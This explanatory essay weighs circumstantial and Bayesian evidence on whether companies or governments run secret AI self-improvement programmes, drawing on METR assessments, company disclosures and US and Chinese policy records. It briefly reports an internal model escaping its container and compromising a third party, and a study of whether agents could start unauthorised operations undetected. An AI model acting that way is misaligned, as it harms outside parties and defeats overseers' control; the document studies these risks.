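# Is a secret programme pursuing recursive self-improvement? What circumstantial evidence can show

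## What would count as a secret programme for self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do most or all of the work of building more capable AI systems, which then build better ones. The leading AI companies say openly that they are working towards it, and none has announced that it has achieved it. A secret programme could be one whose progress is hidden or one whose existence is hidden. It might be a company that doesn't disclose how far it has got, a government laboratory with a classified purpose, or a group that nobody has thought to watch. Whether a secret programme exists therefore has no single answer, because evidence that would reveal one kind can be worthless for detecting another, and some kinds may be much more likely than others.

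### Recursive self-improvement and AI research automation

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, distinguishes AI research and development (R&D) automation from recursive self-improvement. AI R&D automation, or AI research automation for short, is the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. Recursive self-improvement is the full automation of that work, with no need for human intervention. Partial automation is already routine. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

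The idea behind the stronger term goes back at least to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

There are many degrees between the two ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A company that uses a model to suggest hypotheses has automated a little of this work, while one that gives every step to AI systems has automated all of it. If those systems then produce AI systems that are better at research, the process is recursive self-improvement. Real companies are somewhere in between. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI completed 26% of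 its R&D work under only high-level human supervision.

Definitions differ on where recursive self-improvement begins. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, sets the bar at a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes a compounding loop of improvements and holds that this property is already emerging inside frontier companies. Part of recursive self-improvement therefore already exists under the looser definition, and is not secret. The strictest definition would exclude a laboratory where a dozen people still sign off on training runs, however fast its machines were improving one another. "Most or all of the work" is a more useful bar when the subject is secrecy, since any real project would probably keep a few people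 involved.

A closed loop also need not produce an explosion. In Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the outcome after full automation depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to make up for each advance taking more work than the last. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. At exactly 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper emphasises that these figures are very uncertain, and lists shortages of computing power and the length of training runs among the possible obstacles. A hidden programme could therefore exist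 and still make slow progress. The absence of astonishing new products would count against a runaway loop, but much less against a slow one.

### Three separate claims

An *undisclosed company programme* is work at a known AI company that is materially further along than the company has told the public. Without the word "materially", the definition would apply to every company, because they all know more about their own progress than they have published. It clearly applies to a company that says its researchers choose the projects when its AI systems actually choose them, run them and build the next model from the results, but not to one whose disclosures roughly match what an auditor would find inside.

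A secret programme for self-improving AI would have to involve more than an unreleased model. In 2025, most researchers asked about hidden systems for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Companies' valuations depend on investors believing they have a technical edge, so hiding their best work is expensive. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said of a supposed hidden super-model: "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thought this might change once internal systems drive most of a company's research progress, because keeping them from rivals could then be worth more than selling access.

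For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, hidden from the public. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models in-house, and a fifth expected public release. Those who foresaw secrecy mostly cited competitive advantage and scarce computing power. The most common argument for release was that a company that must raise billions every year needs something to show. These forecasts come from a small sample (the interviewers had invited 182 people) and concern what companies would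 have reason to do. They are not reports that any company has done it.

An *unacknowledged state programme* is a government-run effort whose existence or purpose the government officially hides. The claim that one is pursuing recursive self-improvement can be true even if the effort has made little progress. Companies have announced this goal, so only their unannounced progress would be news, but a government's secret adoption of it would be news even without progress. The claim is false if the government merely buys commercial models or uses AI for classified work such as sifting intercepted messages. Secret uses like these don't show whether anyone in government is trying to make AI build its successors. When a company and a government are both involved, a workable rule is that the programme belongs to whichever sets the aims and controls the results. A company that quietly briefs officials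 about its own project is still running a company programme, unless officials direct the project under the company's name.

The remaining possibility is an *unknown-actor programme*, an effort by a group that outsiders do not count among frontier AI developers, meaning those with the most capable systems. Field and colleagues used "frontier AI company" for five firms (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic). That definition suited their interviews, but it leaves out every Chinese developer and would make several famous laboratories unknown actors. A better list includes every developer whose models outside testers regularly measure. A group missing from that list should count only if it has automated AI research at least as far as the known developers have. Otherwise the hypothesis would be trivially true, since hobbyists who let a coding agent modify a small model overnight are,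 in a loose sense, pursuing self-improving AI.

The claim that a secret programme exists "somewhere" is true if any of the three claims is true, so it is at least as probable as the most probable of them. This makes it easy to argue for the modest version, that a company is further along than it has publicly said, and then to talk as if one had shown that a hidden government laboratory exists.

### Which part is secret, and from whom

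A programme can be secret in its existence, its purpose or its progress. If its existence is secret, outsiders do not know there is a project. If its purpose is secret, they can see the building, the budget or the staff but have a wrong or incomplete idea of what these are for. For example, a data centre whose owner says it serves cloud customers might be training successive generations of AI systems that do research. If only its progress is secret, outsiders know who is pursuing recursive self-improvement but not how close they are to achieving it.

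The leading companies have made the existence and purpose of their programmes largely public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Such a company could still hide how far along it is. Kwon and Casper's survey of American and European rules suggests that outsiders would also have trouble establishing existence and purpose on their own. Systems that a company uses only internally don't generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that systems on the market do, and regulators cannot reliably establish on their own which ones exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. One federal bill, introduced in September 2025, would have let officials demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but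 they would first have had to know which company to ask. Chan and colleagues similarly concluded in September 2026 that substantial automation of AI research could happen without being visible from outside, and that existing reporting rules do not cover it well.

Whether a programme is secret also depends on who doesn't know about it. When the researchers in Field and colleagues' study spoke of "internal" systems, they generally meant systems withheld from the public and customers, but not necessarily from government agencies. One of them, at a frontier company, expected that if a firm tried to keep such a system to itself, "the US government would intervene and the FBI would raid them". This prediction assumes the government would find out. Kwon and Casper describe two 2025 state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that already require developers to summarise their internal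 use of AI every quarter and to give regulators confidential summaries of the risks, though without the underlying test data. State officials may therefore know things about a company's internal systems that the press doesn't.

Rivals may know even more. A few of the interviewed researchers doubted that any company could keep a lead through secrecy, because of job changes, independent discovery and espionage. A foreign intelligence service could know a lot about a programme that the public has never heard of, and have its own reasons not to publish. Public evidence can settle only whether a programme has stayed secret from the public, so a lack of it does not show that nobody outside the programme knows.

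### How evidence changes the odds

Nearly all the evidence on these claims is circumstantial. It consists of facts, such as unexplained spending or a sudden halt in publishing, that fit a secret programme but also have other explanations. The standard tool for weighing such evidence is Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise an initial degree of belief as evidence comes in.

The starting point should, if possible, be a *base rate*, which is how often something happens in a relevant class of cases, before considering the particular evidence. The starting probability should not be zero, because then no evidence could change it. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian and a theorist of thinking machines, gave the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason.

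The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how probable the evidence is if the programme exists, divided by how probable it is if the programme does not. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

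or in symbols, with *H* for the hypothesis and *E* for the evidence,

P(*H* | *E*) / P(not *H* | *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)] × [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)]

where P(*E* | *H*) stands for the probability of the evidence supposing that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a certain programme exists are 1 to 9, and we then learn a fact that is twice as likely if it exists as if it does not. The new odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2 in 11, or about 18%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such situations, 100 contain a programme and 900 do not. If the fact turns up in 40% of the situations with a programme and 20% of those without, it turns up in 40 situations with a programme and 180 without. A programme therefore exists in 40 of the 220 situations where the fact turns up, or about 18%.

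If a fact is twice as likely with a secret programme as without one, it raises odds of 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, or from 10% to about 18%, so the programme still probably does not exist. The fact would have to be nine times as likely with a programme as without one to bring those odds to even. The starting odds matter just as much, because the fact that is twice as likely raises odds of 1 to 99 only to 2 to 99, or about 2%. The absence of a leak also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely a real programme would have been to leak by now.

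People most often go wrong by asking only whether a fact fits the hypothesis. Suppose a company finishes a powerful model and keeps it in-house for six months. We would expect this of a company secretly using the model to build its successor, so say it happens in 90% of such cases. But Field and colleagues note that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before it released GPT-4 in 2023. If companies without a secret programme also hold back their models 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds remain at 1 to 9, and the fact gives the hypothesis no support. If they did so only 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1.5 and the probability would rise from 10% to about 14%.

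So the denominator of the ratio, the probability of the evidence if there is no programme, needs the most care. It is hard to estimate because "no programme" covers many explanations, each with its own chance of producing the same fact. A company may be testing a model for safety. It may also sell only a smaller version because the full model is too expensive to serve to customers, or because it fears that competitors will train their own systems on the model's answers, as one of the interviewed researchers expected. Anyone who overlooks these explanations will set the probability too low and overestimate the strength of the evidence.

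## What do AI companies disclose about automating their own research?

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do. This makes the claim that a company is running an undisclosed programme the easiest of the three to test, because it implies that the company's actions differ from its statements, and the statements are public. Some of what the companies have done is public too, because outside evaluators have worked inside some of them and reported what they saw.

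### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal it set a year earlier of developing an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also said it was making strong progress towards the automated AI researcher it wants by March 2028. Its researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still decide what to work on and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

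Anthropic's figure of 26% is the share of the company's model research and development that its AI model, Claude, "leads" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*). Leading means that Claude, given only a general instruction, does most of a task from start to finish under human supervision. Anthropic does not report any research that runs without people. The other 74% is not free of AI, since Claude can help with a task without leading it.

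Counts of code and experiments tend to overstate how much AI speeds up research. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, and the company's caution that this probably doesn't make them eight times as productive. OpenAI likewise expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures, because research has many bottlenecks. For example, if writing code takes up a third of the time on a project, agents that did it instantly would make the project only one and a half times as fast.

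Coming up with new ideas may be one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent frontier models could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just devised and the models had never seen. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement it brings, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one innovation, and a stronger model inside a company might do better. Still, it would be odd for models that score 15% here to be running a research programme by themselves.

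The people doing the work expect this to change. Field reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive, signed an open statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which a company trying to avoid suspicion about its work would be unlikely to do.

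### How much faster the research is going

The most detailed outside check comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, and that their combined work equalled about two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

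Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends heavily on the method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative choices. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

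A faster pace doesn't have to come from AI, since companies also buy more chips and hire more people. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If that means 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution.

Outsiders would have struggled to see this acceleration in the models on sale. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of internal models rule that out. This directly shows that public products can give a misleading picture of a company's rate of progress.

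But secrecy doesn't explain all of the surprise. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR reported, included an estimate of at least 1.5 times. Some observers underestimated the speed-up because they had discounted what the company told them. This was understandable, because AI companies gain from sounding impressive, and a true announcement of rapid progress looks much like an exaggerated one.

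Several people have extrapolated these trends. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Such projections assume that no bottleneck slows progress. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot check how thoroughly the evaluators looked or what they found.

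### What the companies hold back

Perrigo wrote in TIME in October (*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, 2026) that outsiders rarely see how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI, even as the same companies warn of its dangers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how disclosure can be limited even in an outside assessment. It begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and could tell readers when a finding depended on redacted material. It also warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so probably no single piece of it would settle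 the matter.

In one case the public can compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. Its public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up of more than 2 "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A company with an indicator at 1.97 can truthfully say that it has not reached 2 and still give most readers the wrong impression.

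Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions for meeting it. Overall progress must be running, or be expected to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

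METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. If so, Anthropic was somewhat further along in automating its research that summer than its August report implied. The public learned this roughly three months after that report, because the company had given an evaluator access.

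The companies also keep their strongest models to themselves, at least for a while, as the commentator Peter Wildeford points out in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. By Wildeford's rough estimate, they also give their AI systems 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders can, so they could do more even with the same model. Accidents sometimes show outsiders some of what an internal model can do. In July 2026, as Field recounts, a model that OpenAI used only internally broke out of its container and compromised a third party. OpenAI had not anticipated this.

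Companies also reveal such models on purpose. In October 2026 OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model, Weinberg reported in *AI's Simmering Question* for The Information. Companies are apparently willing to advertise an internal model's achievements while saying much less about how they use it in their own research.

METR had examined that use in a May study, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Wiblin (2026) describes the study as the first systematic look at what unreleased models could get away with inside the companies that built them. The evaluators concluded that AI agents at all four companies could start small operations of their own without permission, but would have trouble keeping them going undetected. They also found that the agents did very well where they could make many small attempts and get quick feedback, and much worse at messy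 work that depends on judgement. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in four attempts when given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. Deciding which research direction deserves six months of a company's computing power also takes judgement, and the feedback comes late.

METR intends to repeat the exercise about every six months, including for models that never go on sale, but it relies on companies to volunteer because the law requires little of them. Kwon and Casper found that the transparency laws in California and New York also require summaries of internal use, so Wiblin slightly overstates in saying that these laws and the European Union's cover only models on sale. But the summaries are confidential and written by the company itself, which makes them a much weaker check than eleven weeks of access to its data.

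Governments do not automatically get access to the newest systems either. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister to brief him on the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Burnham had them publish the letter the next day. The institute also considers current safety methods to have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

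Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world could be approaching a point where AI development involves little or no human work. He cited a finding by the institute that recursive self-improvement had sped up sharply in recent months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK PM Andy Burnham warns AI could advance faster than humans can* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The finding makes sense as a statement about AI research automation, and read that way it agrees with METR's findings. The institute's own primer uses "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, but the finding cannot mean that, because a process that nobody has reported reaching cannot have sped up.

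Burnham's assessment may not be fully independent of what the companies say, though. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes it to conversations with the institute and with the leaders of AI laboratories. Two days before the hearing, he had telephoned or met Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. The government had to ask the executives even though it has its own specialist testing body.

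### Reasons to hide progress and reasons to show it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects companies to become much more secretive as they approach full automation. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* he guesses that a new frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. He predicts that company leaders will keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) secret for longer than that, while using it to automate their research and build still more powerful systems. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks the leaders will keep it secret mostly because they fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will race harder to catch up, and that somebody will shut them down.

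*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the shift Davidson foresaw, in which a company's best model becomes worth more as a researcher than as a product. The post argues that publicity then becomes risky for the company. A hostile state that stole the model could quickly close the gap, so the company has reason to tighten security and say less. Rivals who still hope to win might redouble their efforts if they learned how far ahead the leader was. A government that understood the situation might order a slowdown or nationalise the company.

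The strongest argument against a secret programme is its cost. The post estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost very roughly $10 billion to $100 billion, within a much wider range of $70 million to $2 trillion, and raises the question of whether private investors would pay that much for something kept from the public. Other large private projects suggest they might. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in current money, and three energy companies financed the $54 billion Gorgon gas project in Australia. A secretive AI company could also keep selling weaker models, or earn money from its best ones in a field such as quantitative finance, where a little extra intelligence is worth a lot.

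The comparison with tunnels and gas fields is weaker than it looks, because the investors in those projects knew what they were paying for. An AI company that wants tens of billions of dollars must either show investors its progress or ask them to take it on trust, and the more investors it tells, the harder the secret is to keep. Anthropic, for example, told prospective shareholders in a public share filing that it might soon cross its own acceleration threshold.

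Openness also helps with hiring, since talented people like to work somewhere well known, and some founders enjoy building in public. A company might even need customers for training, if the best way to improve a model turned out to be learning from millions of interactions. The post accepts all of these points, and also that enormous data centres are hard to hide and that foreign intelligence services would probably discover a secret programme. But several of these points weaken as automation advances. A company whose AI systems do most of the research needs fewer recruits, and fewer people have to know what the systems are doing. Most of the data centres would already exist, and those that serve customers look much like those that run internal research agents.

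A commenter doubted the post's premise, arguing that a secret explosion requires a sudden and enormously valuable jump in ability, whereas a slightly worse model is often cheap and good enough for most customers. The commenter also argued that competition would hold down the value of a lead, that experience so far was evidence against secrecy, and that if only one or two firms could attempt such a thing, outsiders would at least know whom to watch. The author replied that progress that looks smooth inside a company can look jumpy from outside. If models improve faster while the company releases them at the same intervals, each public release will be a bigger step than the last.

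This reply matters because it means the gap between internal and public models can widen without anyone deciding to hide more. For example, at the old rate of progress, Kokotajlo's lag of three to nine months leaves the public three to nine months' worth of progress behind. If the rate of progress doubles, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the same lag leaves the public behind by what would once have been six to eighteen months' worth.

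The author considers a secret intelligence explosion "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Kokotajlo expects secrecy by default, although he thinks the company will bring in the White House. They differ mainly in how they weigh the incentive to attract investors and customers against the fear of interference. Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy because he thought announcements would speed up the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals will race as hard as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will learn what is going on even if the American public doesn't. If he is right, secrecy benefits a company less than its leaders think, though they may continue to overestimate it.

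The events of 2026 fit neither view perfectly. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping its competitors, a motive both writers had predicted. But it also invited METR in and let the group publish an awkward conclusion, and OpenAI announced its research intern as soon as it thought it had one. Kokotajlo had proposed that companies publish their best internal scores on all the measures that matter once they reach a set level of capability. METR's report, which includes scores for internal models, is a partial, voluntary version of this at one company.

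### The documented gap and the conjectured loop

The weak form of the company hypothesis is true. Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models stronger than the ones they sell. Anthropic has left much of the evidence about its rate of progress unpublished, and at least once its private estimate was less reassuring than its public one. None of this required a leak, and most of it came from the companies' own publications and an evaluator they had given access.

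It is harder to say whether the gap is as material as a hidden programme would require. The difference between "not yet by a factor of 2" and 1.97 is numerically tiny, though it may have decided whether Anthropic had reached one of its own warning thresholds. The gap between internal and public models is the most likely to be material. But a firm can have ordinary reasons to keep a model in-house, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, so doing so is weak evidence that the model is building a successor in secret.

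The claim that a company has already closed the loop and is concealing it remains conjecture. For Anthropic, there is fairly good evidence against it as of October 2026. METR's evaluators, who had spent eleven weeks with the company's staff and data, estimated that the speed-up was a factor of about 2 and would have been surprised by a figure well above 3. A runaway loop should have produced a higher number, unless it had only just begun. A slow loop could be consistent with these figures, but the evaluators would have had to miss it in both the interviews and the data on how the company uses AI, or Anthropic would have had to keep it from them.

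There is less evidence against a secret programme at the other companies. METR's May study also covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the agents' judgement was too poor for them to run a research programme alone. But that was half a year and several models ago, and the study tested what the agents could get away with, not how much they sped up research. For OpenAI, the public evidence also includes the company's own account of its research intern and its statement that people still make the important decisions. If OpenAI had an undisclosed programme, that statement would have to be false, and so far no public evidence shows that it is.

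## What suggests that a government might be running one?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but no outside evaluator has spent that long in a classified laboratory. What is offered as evidence of an unacknowledged state programme therefore consists of public proposals, official bodies, purchases and refusals to release documents, nearly all of it concerning the United States and China. Most of it points to something else, such as a project that somebody wants but doesn't have, or commercial models that military and intelligence staff use in secret.

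### American calls for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* described something closer to a huge procurement scheme than to a secret laboratory. Congress would let the executive branch sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves orders to the front of suppliers' queues.

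The recommendation is weak evidence that a programme already existed, and it may even count slightly against one. Commissioners who knew of such a programme would have had no reason to ask for it, although officials could have kept a classified project from them. The recommendation is better evidence of motive, because it shows that influential people wanted the government to race for AGI two years ago. That makes it a little more likely that somebody in government has since started a programme.

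Five months later, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) described in detail how a secure project might work. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, drew on a year's work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and executives at AI companies. They blacked out parts of the text, many of them in discussions of security weaknesses or of ways to disrupt Chinese projects. They had reason to withhold such material whether or not a programme existed, so these redactions don't show that one did.

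The parts they did publish are evidence against an American programme, at least as of April 2025. They wrote that "right now, we aren't building the right kind" of project, and complained that the government knew too little about what the companies were doing. They thought that the Chinese Communist Party might, at any given time, have a better idea of OpenAI's latest advances than the US government did. Most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, some of them in government, doubted that the government could run such a project well from day to day.

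Harris and Harris also thought a national project would be hard to pay for and hard to hide. They expected it to cost significantly more each year than the $300 billion the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025, which is close to a fifth of federal discretionary spending. It would need a new data centre, and local records or freedom-of-information requests could reveal details of the site. Harris and Harris could have missed a tightly held programme, but they spent a year asking insiders how to start one, so they were fairly well placed to hear of any that existed, and they reported none.

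### The Super Intelligence Force and the withheld framework

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force for coordinating federal policy, although its name and choice of leader make it sound like a programme to build superintelligence. Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explained in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal…* (2026). The force's other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and its duties include outreach to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies. A government could use a public body like this as cover, but nothing in the announcement involves building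 a model.

The Trump administration's refusal to describe its AI testing framework is a real case of secrecy. The framework is voluntary and lets the government review advanced models before companies release them. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, announced that the non-profit Protect Democracy was suing to obtain it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

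On 30 October, officials withheld all 30 records they had found, 60 pages in total, partly on the ground that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. Twenty-eight records are messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. Officials said the names came from confidential customer lists. The other two records are the framework and a draft executive order, each seven pages long.

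These records concern the government's access to models that companies build. The government could withhold them for reasons of national security and commercial confidentiality whether or not it had a programme of its own, so the refusal barely changes the likelihood that it has one. Even full disclosure wouldn't have settled the question, because Protect Democracy had asked only about the framework and a related scheme. The reply covered the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and one bureau of the Commerce Department, but not the Pentagon, the Department of Energy or the intelligence agencies, where a hidden programme would more likely be.

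### Permission to build in secret

The most suggestive American document is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the White House published in June. It lets national security agencies develop AI internally where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders a plan for high-security computing facilities that could run next-generation AI systems at scale, and provides for a classified annex. Anyone starting a hidden programme would want the permission and the computers, and the annex would be a natural place to authorise it.

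All of this has ordinary explanations too. An intelligence agency needs secure computers to run even a purchased model on secret data, and classified annexes are common in national security directives. Under the memorandum, agencies adapt commercial or open-source systems by default. Classified work with such systems would explain the secrecy even if no one were trying to make AI build its successors.

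Another of its instructions is hard to reconcile with a secret programme that has overtaken the companies. Agencies must buy the most advanced models faster, to close the gap between what the public and national security staff can use. So in June 2026 the White House believed that its national security staff had worse AI than the public. That doesn't rule out a small or recent programme, or one that most agencies know nothing about.

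### What the Chinese army buys

The Chinese state directs much more of its technology sector than the American government does, so hidden state control is easier to imagine there. The USCC wrote in 2024 of "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts" to develop advanced models. However, the public record of the Chinese army's AI work consists mostly of purchases.

Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, have analysed thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In April 2026 they reported in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that PLA units ask for models from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, analyse flight paths and compare images.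 Another wanted a practice range for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and similar models. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with existing DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips are enough to run or adapt such models, but far too few to train a leading one.

As far as McFaul and Bresnick know, commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. But they studied published tenders, and a secret programme would be unlikely to publish tenders for its chips. Ordinary units would also keep ordering DeepSeek if nobody had told them of anything better. The tenders are therefore good evidence of how most of the army gets its AI, but only weak evidence that no hidden effort exists.

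China's data centres are a more ambiguous sign. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the non-profit SCSP, describes a "state-directed campaign" that had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. At least 88 of the 856 organisations involved, about one in ten, had documented ties to the PLA, the defence industry or bodies under US sanctions, but China's policy is to combine civilian and military technology. The campaign also has a declared economic purpose. The central government wants to move computing to western regions with plentiful clean energy, and cities subsidise computing time for AI developers. The data centres would give a hidden project somewhere to operate, but we would expect China to build them even without one.

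The Chinese state is also partly open about its interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Strider and SCSP found no overarching central policy on AGI, but the state-linked Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly works towards it. The institute's experts have argued for pursuing AGI during the annual meetings of China's legislature and top advisory body.

Harris and Harris offered further signs that Beijing was making superintelligence a national priority. DeepSeek reportedly made certain employees hand in their passports, local governments called headhunters who tried to poach its staff, and would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee. These reports are stronger evidence than the data centres because they concern state control over the people and money behind one AI developer. Such measures would be somewhat more likely if the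 state were directing DeepSeek's research, but a government that merely regarded the company as a national asset would probably guard it in much the same way.

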